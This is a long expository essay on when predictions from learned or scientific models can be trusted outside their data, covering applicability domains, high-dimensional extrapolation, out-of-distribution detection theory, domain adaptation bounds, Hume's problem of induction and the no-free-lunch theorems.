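An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Random experimentation scores badly even if it eventually succeeds, so the test measures how efficiently a player collects data.

According to the foundation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release, 0.50% after a revision in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the games. A model that took about 26% more actions than the baseline on every level would get that score, but a mixture of excellent and failed games could produce the same average.

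On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the record of earlier events it can use. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 37-point difference is still relevant to what a learner can infer, because the games were the same and the system changed in how it handled its past observations.

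### Easy and hard cases

Neither the amount of data nor the length of the rules explains which attempts succeeded. The two programs with numbers were about equally long, but people quickly found one and had not found the other almost two years later. Data from the chip at 1.5 gigabytes per second did not reveal its adder, but a few kilobytes were enough to reveal the queue.

The successful solvers could confirm each step before attempting the next. The right number format produced short decimals, and the right page width in Heller's message produced a frame. A commenter on *Challenge* advised designers of future puzzles to put a recognisable regularity into every layer, so that people can tell whether they are making progress. A program that calculates for ten minutes may give no sign of progress, because a guess that is almost right can produce output that looks completely wrong.

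The solvers also started with the right ideas, because people had designed the puzzles using familiar concepts such as doubles, prime numbers and images made of pixels. A natural system may be built from parts that researchers don't already know, and the standard methods of neuroscience could not lead researchers to the idea of an adder even when one was present.

Choosing the inputs helped GPT-4o, and ARC-AGI-3 would be impossible without it. But the chosen inputs have to isolate the part being studied. Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor, but the games always used many of the chip's functions at once. They expected the experiment to produce more meaningful results if the chip only repeated a single arithmetic operation.

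## The domain in which a model applies, and how its edge is found

People who have worked out a system from its behaviour usually go on to use their model under conditions that nobody recorded. How far they can safely go depends on the model's domain of applicability. If f(x) is what the system does under conditions x and m(x) is what the model predicts, the domain for an error tolerance ε is

D(ε) = all x for which |f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ε.

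The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(length / gravity), ignores the width of the swing. Wide swings take longer, by a fraction of roughly θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle from the vertical in radians. The formula therefore has a definite domain only for a stated tolerance. The domain ends at about 7° for a tolerance of 0.1%, about 23° for 1%, and about 69° for 10%.

The domain also differs from the range of the data. Someone who has timed a pendulum only on swings of up to 5° has a formula that is accurate to within 1% for swings out to more than 20°. A model can also fail between its data points. A footbridge that hardly moves when engineers shake it once a second or three times a second may sway violently at twice a second.

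This definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows f(x) for a case that hasn't happened yet. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, notes that researchers can tell whether a case was inside the domain only after applying the model to it. To find the edge beforehand, they need either a theory that covers more cases than the model or an indirect sign that the model may fail.

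### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had completed nearly one orbit since its discovery, and it was not where Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. He sent the position in a letter to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune within 1° of that position on the night he received the letter, in September 1846.

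By 1859 Le Verrier had confirmed a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was advancing about 43 arcseconds a century, by modern figures, faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He concluded that another planet was pulling on Mercury. When an amateur astronomer reported an object crossing the Sun that year, Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for the planet for decades, but it does not exist. General relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915.

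Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times. A predicted orbit depends on a law and on a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, so when the prediction fails, either may be wrong. He kept the law and added a body to the list. After this had worked for Neptune, it was reasonable to try it again for Mercury. He could not have discovered his mistake from the record of Mercury's motion, because a suitable planet would have produced the same drift.

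General relativity gives the size of what Newton's law leaves out. In each orbit, the closest point advances by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated the orbit is.

| Planet | Extra advance in arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 |
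| Venus | 8.6 |
| Earth | 3.8 |
| Mars | 1.4 |
| Jupiter | 0.06 |
| Saturn | 0.014 |
| Uranus | 0.002 |
| Neptune | 0.0008 |

With a tolerance of ten arcseconds a century, only Mercury lies outside the domain of Newton's law. At one arcsecond, all four inner planets lie outside it, and at a hundredth of an arcsecond, only Uranus and Neptune remain inside. Le Verrier had tested the law successfully on the motion of Uranus, but he could not have found this edge there, because the effect was far too small for any telescope of his time to detect.

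Physicists now routinely find the edge of a simpler theory's domain by writing the wider theory's prediction as the simpler theory's prediction plus corrections. The domain ends where the first neglected correction exceeds the tolerance. For a pendulum, that correction is θ²/16. For Newtonian gravity at a distance r from a mass M, it is of the order of GM/(rc²), which is about 0.000000025 at Mercury's distance from the Sun but between 0.1 and 0.3 at the surface of a typical neutron star. Small corrections can also accumulate over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century, but an astronomer who needs its position only for next month can use Newton's law.

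This method requires the wider theory, which Le Verrier did not have. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a general version of his difficulty. Two systems can behave identically under every recorded condition and still differ elsewhere, so new conditions can be harmless in the first system and cause a problem in the second. Suppose a test based on the record raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in the first system. If enough of the new conditions lie outside the record, the test will detect the problem in the second system at most 5% of the time. A better test needs an assumption that connects the old conditions with the new ones, and that assumption has to be justified separately.

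### Inside and outside the data

With one variable, *interpolation* is prediction between the smallest and largest recorded values, and *extrapolation* is prediction beyond them. With several variables, the *convex hull* usually takes the place of this range. It is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many people assume that learned models work well inside the hull and badly outside it.

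Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this picture fails when there are many variables. Suppose a learner has 1,000 data points and receives a new case from the same source. The chance that any given value in the new case lies within the recorded range is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. But if each case consists of 1,000 independent values, the chance that all of them lie within range is only about 13.5%. Falling inside the convex hull of the data is even less likely, because every weighted sum of the values must also lie within the range of that sum in the data.

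They quote a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones falls to zero if N stays below

2^(d/2) / d.

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new images fall inside the hull once a trained neural network has condensed each image into 512 numbers. When they used ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test photographs from the ImageNet collection lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

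Networks classify test photographs outside the hull well, so being outside it cannot be what makes a prediction fail. The theory of learning from random examples requires only that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, not that they lie inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that with many variables, even cases from the same source require extrapolation in the geometric sense, meaning prediction outside the hull.

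Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that whether a test point lies inside the hull of the training data depends on the coordinates. For example, if a lamp on the rim of a wheel is recorded at 0° and 90°, its position at 45° is halfway between the two when described by angle, but off the straight line between them when described by horizontal and vertical position. He took networks that represent each image by 128 numbers and trained a second network to compress these into a few. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to classify the images about as accurately as before, and in these coordinates most test images lay inside the training hull.

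Compression makes this result easier to get, because points are more likely to lie inside a hull in fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this using the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the hull of the others, yet popular methods for plotting such data in two dimensions place many corners in the middle of the plot. But Bonnasse-Gahot's coordinates kept nearly everything the networks needed for their task, which is a good reason to prefer them to raw pixels. Even in those coordinates, he found that an image's closeness to individual training images predicted accuracy better than whether it lay in their hull.

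Others have proposed measuring how crowded the data are around a new case. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a version in which one counts the k nearest of M data points and finds the volume V that they occupy. The local density is then

(k − 1) / (MV).

A hole in the middle of the data is inside the hull but has a low density, which fits the footbridge case.

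Distance alone does not determine the size of the error. According to *Into the danger zone* (2026), typical error bounds add a term for the distance between the training and test distributions to the ordinary error, and they become useless for large shifts. For one class of very smooth functions, the error outside the training distribution still fell as the number of training examples grew, but more slowly than the error inside it. This result assumes that the system is smooth, so it would not apply to a model of the lamp box, which has a heat-sensitive switch.

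### Measures that practitioners use

Regulators sometimes accept a computer model's prediction that a chemical is toxic, based on its molecular structure. In November 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five requirements for such models in its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. The third is "a defined domain of applicability", which remains on the OECD's 2023 checklist. The requirement does not specify how to define the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, offers 11 methods, including hulls, distances to the nearest training molecules and *leverage*.

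For a straight line fitted to n molecules with a single measured property x, the leverage of a new molecule is

h = 1/n + (x − average)² / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

Suppose the six training molecules have values of 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 5 and their squared deviations sum to 58. A common rule places a molecule outside the domain if h exceeds three times the number of fitted constants divided by n. A line has two constants, so the limit here is 3 × 2 / 6 = 1.

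| New molecule | Leverage | Distance to the nearest training molecule |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.17 | 2 |
| x = 10 | 0.60 | 1 |
| x = 12 | 1.01 | 3 |

The molecule at 5 is the safest possible case when judged by leverage, and the one at 12 is just outside the domain. But if a chemist accepts only molecules within 1.5 of a training molecule, the one at 5 is outside and the one at 10 is inside. The two measures rest on different assumptions. If the true relationship is a straight line with equally large random errors everywhere, the uncertainty of the fitted line is proportional to √h and is smallest at the average. If toxicity might peak between 3 and 7, predictions in that gap in the data are risky, and leverage cannot reveal the gap.

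Both measures can use only the properties someone recorded. The lamp box's notebook had no column for temperature, so a temperature of 45 °C would not have changed a day's leverage or its distance from the data.

Researchers also choose the cutoff for how much a new case may differ from the training data before the model no longer applies. For environmental maps, such as maps of soil or vegetation, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes the "area of applicability", which Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021. Researchers hold back parts of the data in turn, predict them from the rest, and record how much the held-back places differ from the training places. The measured accuracy applies only to places that differ no more than this. Randomly chosen places usually have close neighbours in the training data, so holding them back gives a much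 smaller area than holding back whole regions.

In materials science, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, define a model's domain by the density of the training data and choose the cutoff from the model's errors. As *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) explains, they count a group of predictions as outside the domain if it is worse than a naive model's, then find the density that best separates the groups inside from those outside. A model that always predicts the average has a typical error equal to the spread of the data. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), a search for materials that hold on to their electrons unusually tightly or loosely,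 needed highly reliable predictions, so it set the cutoff where the error was about half that spread. As with the pendulum, the different tolerance gave a different domain, and the paper notes that there is no universal truth about which cases are inside.

Another approach is to train several models on different parts of the data and distrust them where they disagree. The review of atomistic modelling reports that such disagreement closely tracks the density measure. But models that share an inductive bias can also share a mistake. If ten people each time small swings and fit a constant c in the formula

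period = c × √length,

they will agree closely about a swing of 80°, and the real period will be about 14% longer than all ten predictions.

*Prediction intervals* have a similar weakness. Suppose a forecaster ranks the errors from 999 test cases from smallest to largest and uses the 950th as the margin for every new prediction. Whatever the model, the true value will fall within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the new case comes from the same source as the test cases. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions have changed. Margins based on the outer planets would have been much too narrow for Mercury. Schultz and colleagues found that predictions and the estimates of their uncertainty both became unreliable far from the training data, where people most needed those estimates.

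### Whether a detector can be learned

A computer could also learn to flag unfamiliar inputs, so that a person can deal with them. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when this is possible. The detector trains only on familiar cases. In use, a share α of the cases comes from some other source, and in the simplest version of the problem the error rate is

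(1 − α) × (share of familiar cases flagged) + α × (share of unfamiliar cases missed).

Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule for every combination of sources under consideration.

If every combination is possible, detection is not learnable with any nontrivial class of rules, because familiar and unfamiliar readings can overlap. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones from 8 to 18. Between 8 and 10, the best rule accepts readings if most cases are familiar and flags them if most are not. The training data contain no information about the unfamiliar readings or their share of all cases, α, so they can't show which rule is better. If the detector accepts readings in the overlap and α turns out to be 90%, its error rate is 18%, whereas flagging them would have given 2%.

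Fang and colleagues prove that detection can fail even when the sources never overlap. Their proof covers classes of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. It assumes that at least one rule flags each input, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning to succeed, but detection can still fail because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar cases may lie.

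For standard networks that are large enough, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the result helps little in practice. The later *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar negative results for detectors that only rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, a task in which α doesn't matter.

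Detection is easier if a gap at least τ wide separates the sources of familiar and unfamiliar cases. The detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that if the familiar region is also limited in size, the number of examples needed has a fixed upper bound. That bound can be enormous, since covering a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 10τ takes more than 10²⁰ neighbourhoods of radius τ.

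Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker standard, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the source, with no limit common to all sources. They disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that, even under this standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases does not guarantee that a detector can succeed. If the familiar region is convex and the familiar cases are spread over it with a continuous density, a detector can succeed by accepting only cases in the convex hull of its examples. But Balestriero and colleagues showed that, with many variables, nearly all new familiar cases fall outside the hull unless the data set is enormous, so this detector would reject them.

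These theorems concern the worst case, and detectors often work well on standard tests, where the unfamiliar images usually look very different from the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives another reason. Most detectors reduce each input to a single score, and different distributions can produce the same scores. If the score is the distance from the centre of the data, for example, the detector will miss the change when all new cases move to one side but keep their usual distances. Even a perfect detector would identify unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. If someone had recorded only 5° pendulum swings, it would flag a 15° swing, although the formula is accurate to half a percent there.

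### Extrapolation tests that turn out to be interpolation

Researchers often test extrapolation by leaving a whole category out of the training data. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 such tests on databases of simulated materials. In each test, a model predicted a property, such as the energy of forming a compound from its elements, for compounds with an element or type of crystal symmetry absent from its training data. The models did surprisingly well. In the tests that left out one element at a time from one large database, the best neural network explained over 95% of the variation in energy in 85% of cases, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%.

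They then examined where the test compounds lay in the models' representation of materials. Most were in regions that the training data covered well, including 92% of the compounds with five or more elements. Earlier researchers had trained models on simpler compounds and presented their good predictions for these more complex ones as an emergent ability of large networks. With magnesium left out of the training data, 76% of its compounds were still inside the covered region, but with oxygen left out, 87% of its compounds were outside, and the predictions for those explained almost none of the variation.

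How the elements were described to the models explains much of this. Most of the models received each element's properties, such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element lay between known ones. A language model that read the elements' names as text did worst in most of these tests, perhaps because nothing in its input indicated which elements are alike. Whether a test requires interpolation or extrapolation can therefore depend on the model's input.

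These percentages depend on a two-dimensional map of the data and a chosen density cutoff, and Balestriero and colleagues' cube shows that such maps can make cases look more central than they are. Density predicted errors only on average. But the map did separate good predictions from bad ones within a single test, since predictions were accurate for the few oxygen compounds inside the covered region.

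More data helped only inside the model's domain. When the training set contained no hydrogen compounds, increasing it from about 10,000 to a million compounds reduced the error on familiar materials but made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. With little training data, the network's errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero. With more, they shifted towards overestimates and became more scattered. Every model the researchers tried overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, so comparing models might not have revealed the problem.

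## What justifies a prediction beyond the data

More data about other materials made the predictions for hydrogen compounds worse, because those data did not show how hydrogen behaves. Philosophers have long argued more generally that observed cases never logically imply anything about unobserved ones. David Hume published the best-known argument for this in 1739, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer it.

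### Hume's argument

Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia entry, reconstructs his argument from eight premises:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, relying on reasoning alone, or probable, relying on experience.
2. The inference about bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the uniformity principle.
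3. A demonstrative argument establishes only conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, because nature could change tomorrow.
5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose its own conclusion.
7. If no argument supports the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next.
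8. Without such a chain of reasoning, the inference is not justified.

So logic alone cannot establish that nature is uniform, and any argument for it from experience is circular. Hume thought people make such inferences out of habit, and he did not recommend that they stop. He thought this instinct might serve them better than reasoning would.

Some philosophers reply that it would be enough to prove that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Henderson notes that the possibility of a poisonous loaf does not rule out such a proof. But a calculation of probabilities has to start from some probabilities, and those need justification too.

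### Rules that agree until the next case

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to raise a further difficulty. Suppose an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first observed after 2029 will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

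Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. Suppose "bleen" is defined like "grue" but with the two colours swapped. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue for objects observed before 2030 and bleen for all others. Even a proof that the future resembles the past would not show in which respects it does.

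The same thing happens with numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if its nth term is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and with 7 if its nth term is n(n − 1)/2 + 1. Both formulas describe familiar things. Folding a sheet of paper in half repeatedly produces 1, 2, 4 and then 8 layers, while straight cuts divide a pancake into at most 1, 2, 4 and then 7 pieces. A slightly longer formula,

2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6,

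fits the first three terms for every value of c and gives 8 + c as the fourth, so the sequence can continue with any number at all.

Choosing a small hypothesis class does not solve this problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, as on a clock. An unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The natural guess is that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 stays 0. But the formula

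x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, and it turns 0 into 9. The natural guess belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 19² = 361 members. Its rival belongs to another class of 361 rules, all of which start with x³ − 4x². The guarantee for finite classes depends only on the number of rules, so it applies equally to both classes. It assumes that the true rule is in the class, and the three observations do not show which class that is.

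### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned such doubts into theorems about the errors learning algorithms make on inputs outside the training data. They show that every learner does equally well on those inputs when its performance is averaged uniformly over all possible rules.

We can prove this by hand for a box with a lamp and a three-position switch. The lamp is either lit or dark in each position, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the lamp in positions 1 and 2 and has to predict whether it will be lit in position 3. One learner, the imitator, always predicts that position 3 will match position 2, and another, the contrarian, always predicts that it won't.

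| Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Imitator | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | dark | right | wrong |
| dark | dark | lit | wrong | right |
| dark | lit | dark | wrong | right |
| dark | lit | lit | right | wrong |
| lit | dark | dark | right | wrong |
| lit | dark | lit | wrong | right |
| lit | lit | dark | wrong | right |
| lit | lit | lit | right | wrong |

Both learners predict position 3 correctly for four of the eight rules, and so does any other learner. The rules form four pairs, and the two rules in each pair agree on positions 1 and 2 but differ on position 3. Since both rules produce the same data, the learner makes the same prediction for both and is right for exactly one.

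Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who test several learning methods on held-back data. The first adopts the most accurate method and the second adopts the least accurate. Both procedures are ways of getting from data to predictions, so the theorems apply to them too, and the second scientist does as well as the first when averaged over all possible rules. Wolpert acknowledges that it is hard to construct rules for which the second scientist does better, and that no scientist would work this way.

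Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the uniform average. Treating all rules as equally likely means assuming that every unseen output is a fair coin toss, unrelated to anything observed, which would make learning impossible. This is also a strong assumption to make about an unfamiliar system. For a box with 20 buttons, it implies that the lamp almost certainly lights for between 49.8% and 50.2% of the million or so combinations.

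Wolpert says he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing in it. He adds that rejecting it isn't enough, because a non-uniform distribution could favour any learner, and learners still tie when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average only repeats the questionable assumption at a higher level, and they think it is up to Wolpert to justify his weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* objects more bluntly that the theorems contradict our experience of successful learning. But that experience is of the past, and Hume questioned using past experience to predict the future.

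A weaker result still holds, because it involves no average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a rule on which it does badly and some other learner does well. For example, if the lamp is dark twice and then lit, the imitator fails and the contrarian succeeds. So no learner is best for every rule, and each needs an inductive bias that suits the system it models.

Past problems can't supply this bias on their own. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each solved problem as a single observation and the next problem as an unseen case, so the same counting argument applies. They also imagine a population of creatures, each born with a rule that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day the creatures are given a new number, and only those that answer correctly survive. If the first generation contains every possible rule equally often, then after three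 days every survivor has answered correctly three times, but only one in 19 will survive the fourth day. Natural selection can produce good learners only if some rules are already more common than others in the initial population.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a less sceptical conclusion. Many standard methods take as inputs the data and a hypothesis class chosen for the problem. Theorists can prove that such a method does nearly as well as the class allows, which is a good reason to prefer the first of Wolpert's scientists to the second. The user still has to justify that class from knowledge of the subject.

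### A limit on the error in new conditions

A learner that moves to new conditions can often look at the new inputs before making predictions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and then installed for a new user. The new user's messages are available, but nobody has marked which of them are spam. For any rule in the hypothesis class, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

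error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + D + λ.

D is the largest change, from the old conditions to the new, in how often any two rules from the class disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, old plus new, of any single rule in the class.

The proof compares h, the rule in use, with h*, the rule with the smallest total error. Whenever h is wrong in the new conditions, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often in the new conditions than in the old. In the old conditions, they disagree only when one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new conditions is therefore at most its old error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the old and new errors of h*.

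Researchers can estimate D without knowing any correct answers. They train a classifier to tell which of the two conditions each input came from. If no classifier of a suitable kind does better than guessing, D is close to zero. With a finite sample of inputs, the full theorem adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

To illustrate the terms with the lamp box, suppose the class contains three rules: "lit when red is down", "lit when blue is down" and "never lit". The original operator presses red and blue together half the time and neither button otherwise. In one case, a new operator presses each button half the time, independently of the other. In another, the original operator stays but the box heats to 45 °C, a temperature at which the lamp never lights.

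| Change | Rule in use | Old error | D | λ | Limit on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New operator | blue | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| New operator | red | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heat | red | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The watcher can notice the new operator from the buttons alone. The heat does not change these inputs and affects only λ, because no rule about buttons can be right at both 20 °C and 45 °C.

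To calculate λ, one needs to know a rule's error in the new conditions, which requires the correct outputs there. The button records from the hot box are identical to those from a box with no heat-sensitive switch, for which λ would be zero, so one has to look at the lamp to tell the two boxes apart. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes the last term of such bounds as impossible to estimate without labelled data from the new conditions. Anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ can also measure the model's error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining failures than for ruling them out in advance.

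Some methods try to reduce D by transforming the inputs until a classifier can no longer separate old from new. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a counterexample that achieving this, along with a low error in the old conditions, does not guarantee a low error in the new ones. Suppose an old scanner gives brightness values from 0 to 100, with tumours above 50, and a new one gives values from 200 to 300, with tumours below 250. The rule "tumour between 50 and 250" is right for both scanners. Subtracting 200 from the new values makes the two ranges coincide, but the rule learned from the old scanner, "tumour above 50", is then wrong about every new image. If brightness is evenly spread, the transformation reduces D to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

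### What adaptation cannot achieve

Many researchers assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the frequencies of the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even under this assumption, a learner with no correct answers from the new conditions can fail if the inputs differ too much. This can happen even when some rule in the class is accurate in both conditions. The new operator is an example, because the old record fits the red rule and the blue rule equally well.

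Learning can also fail when the training inputs and the new inputs look alike but no rule in the class is accurate on both. Suppose a dial with 1,000 settings controls a lamp, the training data cover only the even settings, and all new cases are odd. Simple rules such as "lit above 500" cannot separate the even settings from the odd ones, and the lamp's response to each setting never changes. But if the lamp is lit at every even setting and dark at every odd one, no such rule is accurate on both.

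A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training cases that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reweighting can greatly improve predictions in one task and ruin them in another, even when the two tasks look identical to the learner.

Even when adaptation is possible, it may take a very large amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner make very strong assumptions about how the old and new conditions are related, and assume that a small class of rules contains one that makes no errors under the new conditions. Even then, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these samples can be unlabeled inputs from the new conditions, which are often much easier to collect than labeled ones.

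### Reasons people give for extrapolating

Despite these results, many extrapolations succeed, and one of the reasons scientists give for trusting them is simplicity. In 1638 Galileo reported that the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time are in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that these numbers could also be the start of the odd primes (with 1 included), which continue with 11, or the first decimals of 359/2,645, which continue with 2. Galileo expected nature to follow simple mathematical rules, and the simple continuation, 9, was correct. Late in life Einstein relied on a similar faith to look for a unified theory of physical forces, but he failed to find one. Norton suggests that Einstein failed because he looked for laws that were simple in the mathematics of four-dimensional space-time, which may have been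 the wrong mathematics.

As with description length, how simple a rule is depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose favouring programs that are short when written by someone who can consult everything they already know. They prove that another method can outpredict this version of Solomonoff's predictor only to the extent that the other method's code already contains information about the data. This is a strong argument for using everything one knows, but it only compares predictors with one another.

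Scientists also trust relationships that have held in varied environments. Once a second operator has pressed red and blue separately, the blue rule fails, but the red rule still holds and will work for a third operator too. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of parts of speech and sentence structure, which are much the same in different kinds of text because they depend on general properties of language. Software that learns them from one kind of text therefore has a good chance of working on another.

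The red rule fails in the heat because all the operators worked at 20 °C. If environments are random draws from a single source, a rule that has held in 59 of them has, with 95% confidence, less than a 5% chance of failing in the next. This bound doesn't apply to a hot August, which does not come from that source. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) calculates how many environments a learner needs, and its guarantees also depend on some rule in the class doing reasonably well across them.

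A known mechanism can justify predictions far outside the data. For example, we can know that a human-sized insect could not live without having to breed one. According to Norton, its body would be too weak to support its weight, and it could no longer breathe by diffusion. But such reasoning requires knowing all the relevant causes and the right laws for them. Le Verrier used Newtonian gravity to predict Neptune correctly, but he also used it to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Similarly, an electrician who had traced the wire from the red button to the lamp could have overlooked the heat-sensitive switch.

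Symmetries can be even more powerful. Galileo claimed that his ratios do not depend on the unit of time. With a unit twice as long, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5. The odd primes fail this test, since 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 11 + 13 are in the ratios 1 to 3 to 6. Norton reports that the only laws that pass for every unit of time make the distance fallen in the tth interval proportional to

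tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number p. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2. Given the symmetry, two measurements therefore determine the entire sequence of odd numbers. Christiaan Huygens found a version of this argument at the age of 17.

The symmetry fails when air resistance matters, because a falling body then takes a characteristic time to approach its top speed. For a skydiver whose top speed is 50 metres a second, the distances fallen in each of the first four seconds are roughly in the ratios 1 to 2.9 to 4.7 to 6.1. The distance fallen each second eventually levels off at about ten times the first, whereas Galileo's ratios grow forever. The symmetry is a fact about falling without air resistance, and people have to establish it like any other fact.

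According to Norton's *material theory*, there are no universal rules of induction, and every good inference depends on facts about its own subject. Marie Curie could infer the crystal form of all radium chloride from a few specks because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. No similar fact holds for size, so she could not infer that all samples would be specks. In a stable climate, a long run of snowy winters is a good reason to expect another, but in a warming climate it is not. On this view, the sequence 1, 2, 4 has no correct continuation until we specify whether the numbers count layers of paper or pieces of pancake.

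People learned these facts by induction too, so Hume's question applies to each of them as well. Norton replies that the regress arises only from trying to justify rules by further rules, and that if his theory fails to stop it, the theory is no worse off than its rivals. In the second reply, he concedes that Hume may remain unanswered. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, reports another objection, raised by the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Richard Dawid, that some inferences seem rational even though nobody knows any relevant local facts.

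The theory is nevertheless useful in practice, because it directs attention to something people can check, such as whether the climate is still stable. It helps less when they don't know what to check, as with the temperature of the lamp box.

### Whether interpolation is any safer

Hume's argument and the no-free-lunch theorem apply to predictions between observations as well as beyond them, although predicting between them usually feels safer. A loaf that nobody ate last Tuesday is as unobserved as tomorrow's. A learner that sees switch positions 1 and 3 and predicts position 2 is again right for exactly four of the eight rules.

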